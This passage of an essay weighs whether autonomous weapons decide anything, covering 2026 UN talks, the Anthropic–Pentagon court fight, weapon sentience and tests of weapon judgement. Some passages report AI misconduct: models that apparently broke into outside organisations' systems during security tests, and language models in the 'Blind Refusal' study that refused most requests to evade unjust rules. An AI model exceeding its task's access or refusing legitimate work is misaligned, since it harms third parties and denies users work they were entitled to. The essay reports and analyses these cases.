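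The group adopted its report on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts weapons that can't comply. But late changes removed all mention of design and development, narrowed the scope from international law to international humanitarian law, and dropped references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but doesn't say which of them wanted which cut.

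The loss of those last four words matters most for the difference between a classifier and a pressure plate. A rule that used them would have demanded much more of the drone than of the mine, without settling whether the drone decides. The US directive has similar language, listing traceability and reliability among its AI principles and calling for a weapon's technology to be "explainable by relevant personnel". Washington can rewrite that policy in 90 days, so accepting such requirements there commits it less than accepting them in a text that other governments can cite against it.

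*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), EJIL: Talk!'s commentary on the report, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". Turkey's closing statement suggests that the answer is partly yes. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey understood the references to control and judgement as neither creating a new legal standard nor requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. According to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*, Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign Stop Killer Robots called the need for human control the document's decisive point. Governments that want a treaty and governments that don't can both accept the wording on human control as long as nobody has to apply it.

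### Who wants a treaty, and why

The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and Washington wanted flexibility over how people exercise their judgement. Governments that resist a treaty generally argue that existing humanitarian law is enough, since it already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. That argument fits the instrument view well, because if the weapon is a tool, the law governing its users already covers it.

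The Congressional Research Service described further arguments that opponents of a ban were making in 2016. They said that research might produce weapons that comply with the law of war better than existing ones, and that a ban would stop this research. They also said that rivals would cheat, that civilian drone technology would spread anyway, and that nobody could enforce a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons without an agreed definition of the term. Supporters replied that people had made similar arguments about blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions before states banned them. The reply is partly fair, but a ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify. An inspector can recognise a cluster bomb by opening it, while an autonomous drone and a piloted one can be the same aircraft with different software.

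The Red Cross wants binding rules that prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those meant to attack people directly, and that restrict all others. According to A News, its reason is that users who can't predict or limit a weapon's effects will struggle to obey the rules that protect civilians. Like the mine treaty, a ban on weapons that target people would apply however accurate the classifier was. A ban on unpredictable weapons would depend on how unpredictable each weapon was. It would cover many learned rules, but it might allow a classifier that testers had studied thoroughly and that searched only a small area, and it might prohibit a weapon with a simple trigger in an unsuitable place.

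Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the convention's review conference in November open formal treaty negotiations. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Brazil's ambassador complained that the technology was moving faster than the diplomacy. The UN human rights office also urged haste, saying that armed groups and criminal gangs could get hold of weapons that target people unless states prohibit them.

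The conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 they will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one finished by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly's First Committee in October. Campaigners have mentioned the Assembly, where no single state has a veto, as another place to negotiate. A treaty made there could pass without the countries that make most of the weapons, as the mine treaty did.

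### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, a contract dispute over autonomous weapons has reached the courts. Anthropic had supplied its Claude AI models to the Pentagon since March 2025 under its own usage rules. That September, the department insisted on access to the models for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a national security risk in the military's supply chain under two separate laws.

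Anthropic's stated reason for its limit on weapons was that current models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own. That reason would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough, and it doesn't depend on whether a model that picks a target decides anything. Heller could make the same claim about reliability in city fighting. The Pentagon's main argument, TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports, was that a private company shouldn't dictate how the military conducts its operations. Both could be right, since Anthropic's claim is about how reliable the models are and the Pentagon's is about who should judge that.

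In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation made under one of the laws because she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The Washington court was applying a different statute, which it held covers a supplier who limits how the government can use a product, even if the supplier means no harm. According to Anthropic's petition for a rehearing, the majority wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

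The Washington court had to form a view of where a model's behaviour comes from, though neither court had to rule on whether it is wrong to let a model choose targets. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the government called the software "subject to manipulation" by Anthropic. The court accepted this because the company trains the model and could in theory send it updates. It also cited occasions when the model had refused tasks from officials. The judges took these refusals as evidence about the manufacturer, which fits the instrument view, whereas a court would ask about a soldier's own reasons for refusing an order.

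As the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out, the second designation remains in force, so defence contractors must still comply with it despite the California ruling. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October. On 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) called a rehearing likely because the full court had overturned three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

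### What a definition by function leaves open

These texts don't settle whether a trained classifier is more than a sensor trigger. When lawyers write that a weapon "selects" a target, they mean that no operator picked it, and on the Red Cross definition even a pressure plate selects targets in this sense. The texts also don't show that classifiers and pressure plates are the same kind of thing. Similarly, legislators set the blood alcohol limit for drivers at a level that police could measure and that would prevent enough deaths, rather than at the point where a sober person becomes drunk.

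Still, defining weapons by function limits the arguments that can support a rule. If the same restrictions cover both minefields and drones, the reasons for them have to apply to both. The reasons that do are mostly about civilians, the size of the area, the length of the search and how well people can foresee the result. Someone who thinks a weapon with a trained classifier wrongs its victims in a way that a mine doesn't, perhaps by offending their dignity, needs a rule with a different basis. The reference to ethical considerations might have helped support such a rule, but it is no longer in the text.

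The definitions also don't fill a responsibility gap. International humanitarian law places its duties on people, so if nobody was careless, defining the weapon as autonomous doesn't give a court anyone to punish.

A definition based on function also doesn't depend on how well a weapon understands what it is doing, if it understands anything. The US directive would put a drone that could understand why refugees matter, and turn back because of them, in the same category as a drone that dives at anything with a hot engine, because both would select and engage targets without an operator once launched.

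## Would sentience change the moral picture?

None of the definitions in those treaties and policies depends on whether a weapon can feel anything. A sentient weapon would plausibly be a moral patient, meaning that people could wrong it. It wouldn't follow that the weapon was also a moral agent, able to act for moral reasons and deserve blame. Many people would still expect a sentient weapon to be very different from a mine, but that expectation conflates being a moral patient with being a moral agent.

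### A dog with a bomb

Suppose an army teaches a dog to crawl under tanks by feeding it there. In a battle, soldiers strap a bomb to the dog and let it go in front of an enemy column. The dog is hungry, so it runs under a tank, and the bomb explodes. Nobody chose that tank, and the dog had learned its rule from experience, so it has a lot in common with the drone. The army has wronged the dog by tricking it into its own death. But nobody would call the dog a murderer, even if it had run under an ambulance, because it didn't know that there were people inside or that anything would explode.

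Likewise, if a baby pressed a button that launched a missile, we would blame whoever left the button within reach.

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, notes that most philosophers seem to think that every agent is also a patient, but sees no obvious reason why there couldn't be an agent that isn't one. That leaves four possibilities for a weapon:

| | People can wrong it | Nobody can wrong it |
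|---|---|---|
| **It can deserve blame** | A human soldier | A robot that understands right and wrong but feels nothing, if such a robot is possible |
| **It can't deserve blame** | The dog with the bomb | A mine with a pressure plate |

A mine that could feel would be like a dog, which has feelings but doesn't deserve blame. To deserve blame, the mine would also need something like a grasp of right and wrong, which toddlers lack even though they can act and feel.

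### What an army could do to a sentient weapon

A drone that dives into its target destroys itself whenever it succeeds. If such drones had feelings like a dog's, Ukraine's Hornet strikes would have meant thousands of deaths in addition to the human ones. Much of the harm might come earlier, during training. Suppose a drone were hurt by the −9 points it receives in the simulator for hitting the wrong thing. If it flew a million practice flights and hit the wrong thing in 2 per cent of them, it would suffer 20,000 times before its first real flight.

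Whether an act would wrong the drone depends on what the drone could feel and want. If it felt pain but had no wish to go on existing, engineers might avoid wronging it by removing the pain. Reprogramming it might then be no worse than curing a dog of a bad habit. But if it had plans and attachments, changing what it cared about would be more like brainwashing a person. Even if using the weapon wronged it, other reasons might outweigh that wrong. It might be right to send a dog into a minefield to save a village, though the handler should still be sorry if the dog dies.

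Sentience may not be necessary for moral standing. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy, in the philosophical sense, can give a being moral standing even if its life can't go well or badly for it. On that view, an army could wrong a weapon that felt nothing. But this kind of autonomy requires far more than hitting a target without a person's approval, and a drone that sorts pictures doesn't have it.

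### Could anyone punish it?

Sentience might also make it possible to punish a weapon. Sparrow holds that a machine can be responsible for a killing only if we can imagine punishing it. We could dock an intelligent robot's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it, but he thinks none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered. The suffering would also have to move us. Leaving the robot's gears unoiled or keeping it from playing chess online would not satisfy a victim's relative who asked whether it had suffered enough. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if it turned out to be innocent.

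Sparrow believes that machines will never reach this standard. He adds that an army would gain little if they did, because such a machine would be a person. Armies want robots so that they can fight without risking their soldiers, but the death of one of these robots should trouble us as much as any other soldier's.

The capacity to suffer isn't enough to make punishment appropriate. Sparrow's child soldiers can certainly suffer, yet he doesn't think they deserve punishment. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley mentions that people in the Middle Ages executed pigs for murder. Pigs can suffer as much as Sparrow requires, but the executions seem absurd because the pigs had no idea they had done wrong.

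Cogley argues that suffering isn't necessary either. Cogley imagines future robots that feel no pain but can tell combatants from civilians, learn from experience and respond to criticism. They would have "machine guilt", a state that represents an act as wrong, represents how serious the wrong was, and makes the robot revise its view of similar acts. When we blame wrongdoers, we tell them that an act was wrong and ask for some acknowledgement, so a robot that could take in the criticism, change and say that it had changed would be a fair target for blame.

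Cogley then asks what punishing the robot would be for, and The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* gives the full argument. We punish people to deter others, restore trust, condemn the act and teach the offender. People may need to feel the pain of guilt to learn the lesson. If a robot could learn it without pain, Cogley thinks that would be an improvement, and that anyone who still wanted the robot to hurt would be asking us to satisfy a sadistic desire. Cogley grants that harmless treatment isn't strictly punishment, and so calls it "punishment*".

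A person can want wrongdoers to suffer without being a sadist. Retributivists believe the guilty deserve to suffer, whether or not anybody enjoys it or learns from it. Cogley points to serious doubts about retributivism but doesn't refute it.

Machine guilt may also be too easy to achieve. Engineers who find that a drone hit a tractor can label the attack a mistake with a penalty of −9 and adjust the drone's weights. This marks the act as wrong, measures how wrong it was and prevents it from happening again, but nobody would say that the drone had felt guilty or made amends. Cogley can reply that the robot itself has to represent the wrong, and here the engineers and their training program do that instead. Cogley also says that the argument doesn't apply to current weapons or those likely in the near future, and allows that engineers might build later ones to correct themselves as soon as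 somebody told them they had done wrong. It is hard to see what punishing such a weapon would add, except for its effect on the people watching.

People may be too ready to blame a machine. Cogley describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie refereed a game and wrongly told every player that they had found only five items. Of the players, 65 per cent held Robovie accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. Most players thought the robot was acting on its own, but the experimenters were controlling it from out of sight. In *Moral zombies*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) likewise calls punishing robots "mere staging" and warns that if we blame algorithms, we will overlook the people who designed, ordered and approved them.

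### The people killed and the people in command

A weapon's feelings would make little difference to the people it kills. Suppose an army can send either a trained dog or a drone with a classifier against an armoured column, and both are equally good at finding tanks. Neither the tank crews nor a family whose lorry is hit by mistake would have more reason to complain about one than about the other. The dog feels hunger and fear, but these involve no consideration for the crews. Skerker and colleagues object to trained dogs as well as robots, and anyone who thinks that victims are owed a human decision should object to both.

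Feelings could even make matters worse. A drone that feels nothing can't enjoy a killing, whereas a sentient one might.

The officer who releases the dog is as responsible for the people killed as a soldier who lays a mine, and is also responsible for the dog's death. If the weapon were a moral agent, it could share the blame, but that wouldn't necessarily reduce its commander's. When an officer orders a soldier to shoot prisoners and the soldier obeys, both are guilty. Responsibility is harder to assign when a weapon that really chooses its own targets goes beyond its orders, but that is because of its choices, whether or not it has feelings.

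Supporters of a ban have also argued that their case does not depend on sentience. In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The philosopher Jai Galliott objected that the real worry was sentient robots. An organiser of the letter, which by then had more than 2,700 signatures, replied in The Conversation that the call for a ban "is independent of whether robots ever gain sentience". The letter warned of an arms race and the reply warned of swarms of cheap armed quadcopters, and both dangers would be the same if the weapons felt nothing.

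### Does a moral agent need feelings?

If moral agency requires feelings, a weapon that felt nothing could never deserve blame, however intelligent it was. The debate is partly about consciousness, which is broader than sentience because it includes any experience, even one that feels neither good nor bad, such as seeing a square.

Véliz argues that agency requires sentience, using the philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot. She asks it to move because it is hurting her, and it steps back. Véliz doubts that it moved because of her pain, since it has never felt pain. To something that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list, perhaps with a number beside each. The cost C in the formula for setting a weapon's threshold is such a value.

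Véliz also thinks intelligence can't make up for a lack of sentience. Psychopaths can be very intelligent and still feel no guilt or sympathy, which suggests that intelligence isn't enough to make someone a moral agent. A killer robot, Véliz writes, can't "become a pacifist after considering the negative consequences of its actions", because it can neither believe in its purpose nor question it.

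The strongest recent case on the other side comes from Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Semler imagines philosophers helping to build a robot that has everything a moral agent needs except consciousness, and asks which of the necessary abilities it would lack:

- **Acting on purpose.** This takes beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take a passport there, without the belief feeling like anything.
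- **Having moral concepts.** A robot wouldn't know what pain feels like from the inside. But it could know that people want to avoid pain, how pain changes what they do, and that causing it is bad.
- **Responding to moral reasons.** If the quick way home would mean injuring a bystander, the robot could notice this, count it against that route and take the longer one.
- **Understanding morality.** People who have never been refugees can understand why being one matters. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus, but we can still see why it is wrong to hurt one.

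Semler then imagines a zombie that has injured someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. Semler sees no reason why the zombie's ignorance of how the injury felt should excuse it.

Véliz replies that moral understanding requires some idea of what pleasure and pain are like, though not experience of every kind of pain, and that everybody in Semler's examples has that idea. A person born unable to feel physical pain can understand why torture is wrong, but has still known fear and grief. Human examples can't settle the dispute because everyone we could test has felt something. Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that such a being is possible is partly speculative.

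Semler and Véliz disagree about what feelings contribute. If feelings contribute information, Semler seems to be right, because a robot could learn without them that a person is in pain and that this matters morally. But Véliz also thinks that feelings are what make a reason matter to someone. Semler replies that a desire is whatever works together with beliefs to produce action, so a robot without feelings could still want people to be well. Whether that would be a real desire or only something that behaves like one depends on what a desire is, which is disputed.

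Other philosophers also disagree about whether responsibility requires consciousness. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, argues against Neil Levy's view that responsibility requires only that information be available for deliberation and action, whether or not it comes with any feeling. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, conclude that consciousness is relevant to responsibility but not necessary for it.

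None of them gives us a reason to blame the drone. In the thesis, Semler argues that even existing language models lack the mental states needed to act on purpose. Véliz claims that you can't persuade an algorithm, only program it. Language models have made this less obvious, since they often change their answers when given a good argument, but it remains true of the drone's classifier, whose only input is a picture.

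### Do any AI systems have feelings?

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that researchers have no confirmed case of a conscious AI to check their tests against, and that most animals would fail tests based on human conversation. Researchers therefore tend to start from theories of consciousness and look for the features that each theory treats as important.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 theories and less formal perspectives on consciousness. It listed 206 indicators, such as whether a system is made of carbon, whether it represents itself, and how well it solves unfamiliar visual puzzles. Experts judged which indicators each system had, and the model calculated how far their answers should raise or lower the probability that the system was conscious. The evidence strongly favoured consciousness in chickens.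 It counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively, and much more heavily against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

The results depend a great deal on the perspective. *First-ever systematic, probabilistic benchmark of AI consciousness*, a summary of the same project, reports that perspectives emphasising complex thinking gave decent evidence that the language models were conscious, while those emphasising biology or having a body gave strong evidence that they weren't.

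Later work has found more suggestive signs. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache think that information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace" that makes it available to many parts of the brain at once. Anthropic researchers found a similar small set of internal states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the model can report on and reason with. While the model was reading a Spanish passage, they replaced its state for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language it was reading, the model answered French, but it kept writing in Spanish. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that the model approximates conscious processing in people. They also urge caution, because the model has no body, no lasting memory of its own past, and little of the activity that a brain sustains by itself.

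*Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* (2026) looked in two of Meta's Llama models for signals like those that accompany consciousness in human brains. It found weak evidence of them in the smaller, older model and much stronger evidence in the larger one. But scientists identified the brain signals by comparing them with what people said they experienced, and we have no equally trustworthy reports from models. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) found that several small models denied being sentient, and that methods for detecting untruths gave no sign that the denials were false. A denial is only modest evidence that a model isn't sentient, because models learn what to say about themselves from human writing and from their developers.

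These findings give little reason to think that a drone's tank classifier feels anything. On Dehaene and Naccache's theory, most processing is unconscious even in people, whose brains can recognise a face without their being aware of it. A tank classifier does one job of that sort and has nothing resembling a workspace. Another theory, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, links consciousness to signals that loop back through a system. In a basic image classifier, signals go one way, from the picture to the score. Some drones may use loops to follow a moving target, but Shiller and colleagues warn that a system can satisfy almost any theory in trivial ways.

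Sentience would require more than consciousness, because some of the classifier's states would have to feel good or bad. The most obvious candidates are the penalties in training, and the drone gets none in flight. Some philosophers think that everything has a trace of consciousness, but that view would not distinguish the classifier from a pressure plate.

We should be less confident about larger models. An army could put a model as complex as Claude into its drones, and the doubts about whether such models are conscious would then apply to the weapons. Cogley thinks that people who build advanced robots have a duty to try to find out whether the robots can suffer before using them. Suppose an army put copies of one model into 10,000 drones and thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the model was sentient. It would be taking a 1 per cent risk of wronging all 10,000 drones, rather than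 wronging a hundred for certain.

The army could avoid the risk of wronging its drones by using a narrow classifier instead of a larger model. But the larger model might be better at detecting that a lorry was full of refugees. If it were, a small chance of wronging the drones would be a poor reason to let more refugees die.

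## Which capabilities would make a weapon more than a trigger?

A drone that spared a lorry because it recognised refugees inside would do something no pressure plate can, whether or not it felt anything. People seem to have abilities like this in mind when they say a future weapon might really decide. In rough order of strength, a weapon might tell targets apart more finely, learn after deployment, plan towards a goal, grasp context, refuse unlawful orders, explain and revise its choices, or have motives that nobody gave it. These abilities differ in how they affect who is responsible for a killing, whether the victim suffers a special wrong, and whether the weapon is an agent.

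A weapon's own explanation of its behaviour is poor evidence that it has any of these capabilities. A language model learns from human writing how people talk about reasons, so it can fluently explain a choice with reasons that played no part in it. A better test is to change something in the weapon's situation and see whether its behaviour changes as it should.

### Discrimination, learning and planning

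Finer discrimination is the easiest ability to test, because testers know what each object is and can count the mistakes. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls modern autonomous weapons an impressive feat of design and a step towards less brutal warfare, but both claims could be true even if the weapons were only better triggers. Sharper recognition also makes it harder for operators to understand what will set a weapon off. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, points out in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that operators can understand the triggers of older defensive weapons more easily, because the targets are simple things like shells in the sky.

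A weapon that learns after deployment adjusts its own weights based on what happens in the field. To test for this, engineers could fly one drone over farmland for a month and an identical one over a port, then show both the same thousand pictures. Any difference in their answers would come from what they had learned. If an attack is scored as a success when the target burns, the drones might learn to attack fuel lorries more often, including one that supplies a hospital. Nobody would have ordered this, and the drones would not have done it when testers certified them.

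This makes responsibility harder to assign, for the reason Matthias gave about the lift. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, adds that a learning system makes best guesses in situations it wasn't trained on, and is more likely to do something nobody expected the further it gets from its training. He still holds commanders and politicians responsible, so they must answer for choices they couldn't control. On Dretske's theory, learning in the field would also bring the drone closer to the rat that stops pressing the bar when the food stops coming, though it would not give the drone a conscience.

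Planning means predicting the results of different actions and choosing between them on that basis. Psychologists can distinguish planning from habit in rats. They teach a rat to press a lever for a particular food, then make the rat ill after it eats that food somewhere else. A rat that presses out of habit keeps pressing, but one that presses to get the food stops. Testers could do something similar with a drone that usually waits for tanks at a bridge, by giving it a map on which the bridge has collapsed. If it flies straight to the only ford without retraining, it is using a prediction about where the tanks will go.

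Butlin thinks it may be reasonable to say that systems like this act for reasons. Planning can also reduce how much the officer foresees. According to Bellaby, an American military roadmap describes autonomy as the ability to develop and select courses of action to achieve goals. An officer who sends such a weapon to cut off a garrison's supplies has chosen the goal but not the means, and may not foresee that it will destroy the pumping station that the garrison shares with a town. Planning is also the first ability on the list that gives real support to the complaint that a weapon chose its victims without the right reasons, because a planner does choose, in a thin sense, and may do so without any moral reasons.

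### Surrender and toy guns

A weapon that grasped context would respond to what a situation means as well as to what it looks like. The law of war often requires this. According to Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), attackers must spare anyone who is in the enemy's power, who is defenceless because of wounds, sickness, unconsciousness or shipwreck, or who has clearly shown an intention to surrender. They must also do everything feasible to check that a target isn't protected. A man with his arms above his head may be surrendering or about to throw a grenade, and a single picture may not show which.

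Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, explains why recognising surrender is hard for robots, though he doesn't think every weapon needs to do it. If only a few seconds pass between launch and impact, the enemy has hardly any time to surrender, so it matters little that the weapon can't recognise it. But he expects weapons that search for hours to stay controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably.

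Testers could check for a grasp of context by using pairs of scenes. In one scene a boy holds a rifle, and in the other he holds a plastic copy, while the street, the light and his posture stay the same. A system that relies on the general look of a scene would give the same answer to both. It would get half of the scenes right, which could be mistaken for a partial grasp of context, but it would get no pair fully right, while random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right. Other pairs should look different but call for the same answer, such as one soldier surrendering with a white shirt and another with a white towel.

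A weapon that passed this test would spare many people and give enemies a real chance to surrender, but it would not be a moral agent. It might detect that a man was surrendering and still attack him because its instructions covered everyone in the area.

### Refusing an unlawful order

A soldier ordered to shoot prisoners has a duty to disobey, even if the officer giving the order promises to take all the blame. Bellaby uses this duty to distinguish soldiers from machines. He says a soldier can always refuse an order and is expected to refuse an unjustified one, whereas a machine's limits are built in.

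But engineers can build refusal into a machine too. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, sketch three ways. The machine could refuse anything on a fixed list. It could run a series of checks, on whether a task is safe and lawful for example, whenever something crosses a threshold. Or it could learn from earlier cases which commands need checking. For a weapon, any of these adds a second condition to the earlier formula. The weapon fires only if

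s(x) ≥ t and r(o, x) < u,

where r is a score for how unlawful the order o seems in situation x, and u is the score at which the weapon refuses. Written like this, refusal looks like one more sensor that blocks firing. But this formula, like the earlier one, would fit a soldier too, so it doesn't settle the matter.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) holds that, from the user's perspective, a machine's refusal is genuine disobedience however engineers implemented it. This is right about the result, since the prisoners survive either way, but they would also survive if the soldier's rifle jammed. We call the soldier's refusal a judgement because it depends on what was wrong with the order. The soldier would have recognised a lawful order and obeyed it.

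Testers can check a machine for the same dependence by varying how an order sounds separately from what it requires. "Burn every vehicle in that column" sounds savage but may be lawful if the column is military. "Clear the third ward by six" sounds routine, but in a hospital full of wounded enemies it may be an order to kill them. A machine that has learned to react to violent words will misjudge both orders.

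The evidence so far comes from language models that answer questions, not from weapons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses tests in which most models refused more than 90 per cent of requests that violated the law of war, and the best refused more than 98 per cent. Some also cited the relevant rules. But the violations were obvious, and the paper calls the ability fragile because it may not hold up in long exchanges, under deliberate trickery or when models work more independently.

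Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested something closer to judgement. They asked 18 model versions from early 2026 for help in getting round rules. In most cases the rule was clearly unjust or absurd, came from someone with no right to make it, or had an exception that plainly applied. The models helped with only about 25 per cent of these requests. They did respond somewhat to the merits, since they helped with just 4 per cent of requests to evade a good rule. The most permissive model, Grok 4, helped with 58 per cent of the first kind but also with a third of the second, so it mostly just refused less often.

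In more than half of the cases involving bad rules, the models discussed what was wrong with the rule, but they often refused anyway. The true figure is probably lower, because the grading software found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. Some of these refusals may have had other good reasons, such as the danger of the workaround, but the models also refused most requests that required no dangerous knowledge. This pattern would be expected if training had produced a detector for rule-breaking and, separately, an ability to discuss whether rules are fair. A refusal is a judgement to the extent that this ability controls the detector. By that standard, these models' refusals were closer to a sensor's response, though not purely that. Companies have since replaced many of these models, and newer ones may do better.

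A weapon that can refuse orders will sometimes do so wrongly, and armies will want to overrule it. Suppose 5 out of 1,000 orders are unlawful, and the weapon refuses 4 of those and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the lawful ones. It refuses about 54 orders, of which about 50 were lawful. Officers would soon see refusals as a nuisance, and they might override the four correct ones along with the others.

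Slavkovik and colleagues, whose examples are mostly household robots and taxis, would let a user override a refusal based on illegality by accepting liability, unless the task endangers other people. Under their scheme, nobody could override a refusal to shell a hospital, but an officer might be able to override a refusal to destroy an empty museum. An officer cannot relieve a soldier of the duty to refuse in this way, because the duty is the soldier's own. If an officer can make a weapon obey by accepting liability, its refusal is still a valuable warning, and an officer who overrides it is plainly responsible for what follows, but the refusal is closer to a safety catch than to a soldier's conscience.

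### Sparing someone the law lets you kill

*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) discusses what soldiers may do when an attack is lawful. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell was there to shoot fascists, but a man in that state was so obviously a fellow creature that Orwell didn't feel like shooting him.

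Shany and Shereshevsky argue that an autonomous weapon, even one that followed the law better than any soldier, would remove the soldier's chance to step outside the logic of war and the enemy's hope that someone might. War in general could change too, because such weapons could attack every lawful target they found, whereas human armies have always used less force than the law allows.

They go too far in saying that what matters is choice itself, including a choice made on a whim. Engineers could program a drone to spare one lawful target in twenty at random. The enemy could then hope to be spared, but only by chance, and few people would think the drone more humane for it. Orwell's choice seems valuable because of what he saw in the other man, not simply because it could have gone either way.

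Shany and Shereshevsky accept that other considerations could override their argument, especially if the weapons greatly reduced suffering. They also accept that their argument would be weaker if engineers built weapons that held fire in some cases where the law allows an attack, though they point out that this restraint would still follow a script. The script would be hard to write because nobody can list every occasion for mercy, as the law lists the people whom soldiers must spare. An officer could still set a drone not to attack lone, unarmed soldiers, and that would be a real mercy, which the officer had decided on in advance.

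### Reasons and motives

A weapon that could explain and revise its choices would have much of what people find lacking in a classifier. Suppose a drone reports that it held fire because a man was wounded. Testers can replay the scene with only the wound removed. If the drone still holds fire, its explanation was wrong or incomplete. To test revision, they might tell the drone that mud often hides medics' armbands. A drone that can revise its choices will then be more careful with muddy uniforms in new scenes, while one that only produces agreement will behave as before. Testers would also have to try bad arguments, since an enemy would certainly use them.

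Arkin objects to weapons that learn their ethics, because such a system can't reconstruct a justification for its choices and its operators can't reliably predict what it will do. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an essay that favours such weapons, replies that people are also unpredictable and make up their justifications after the fact. There is some truth in this, and courts allow for it by comparing a soldier's account with what other witnesses saw and with what the soldier did on other days. A machine's explanations should be checked in the same way.

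In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, Müller (2016) says responsibility requires at least having goals and desires, being able to reflect on them and act against them, and understanding the consequences of one's actions. A weapon that passed the tests of explanation and revision would have some of the capacity for reflection, but it would need desires of its own before it could act against them.

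A weapon would have a motive of its own, in this sense, if it had an aim that lasted from one mission to the next and that nobody had given it, either deliberately or through a careless instruction. Testers could assign the weapon many unrelated tasks and look for something it kept pursuing at the expense of all of them. For example, a drone that repeatedly broke off to guard one village, whatever its orders, might have such a motive. Testers could then block its usual way of guarding the village and see whether it found another, since a habit left over from training would probably stop.

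Such a weapon would be a full agent, but not necessarily a moral agent. If it hated the people it hunted, they would have the same complaint as the racist soldier's victims. If it couldn't reflect on its hatred, it would deserve no more blame than a wolf, and the people who sent it would have to answer for the deaths.

### Where present systems stand

A narrow classifier like the one in the Hornet has only the first ability. The general-purpose AI agents of 2026 have several. These agents are programs built on language models, and they carry out long tasks with little supervision. They plan over many steps, refuse some requests, and often change an answer when someone gives them a good argument. Their weights usually stay fixed between releases, although the agents can keep notes.

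AI models sometimes exceed their instructions. Anthropic (2026) concluded in September that its models had behaved recklessly when they broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests, though it found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. It also said it had been wrong to make strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements.

A weapon that behaved like this would be dangerous because it would carry out its orders so single-mindedly. An officer might send it to destroy one headquarters and find that it had also destroyed a telephone exchange on the way. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons because of a similar worry about reliability.

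| Ability | Who is responsible? | Is the victim wronged in a special way? | Is the weapon an agent? | Narrow classifier | General-purpose agents of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finer discrimination | People | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learning after deployment | People, who can foresee less | No | In a thin sense, at most | No | Mostly no |
| Planning towards a goal | People, who may not foresee the means | Possibly | In a thin sense | No | Yes |
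| Grasping context | People | Less likely, if enemies can surrender | Not by itself | No | Partly |
| Refusing unlawful orders | People, especially anyone who overrides it | Less likely, if refusal is a judgement | Only if refusal is a judgement | No | Partly |
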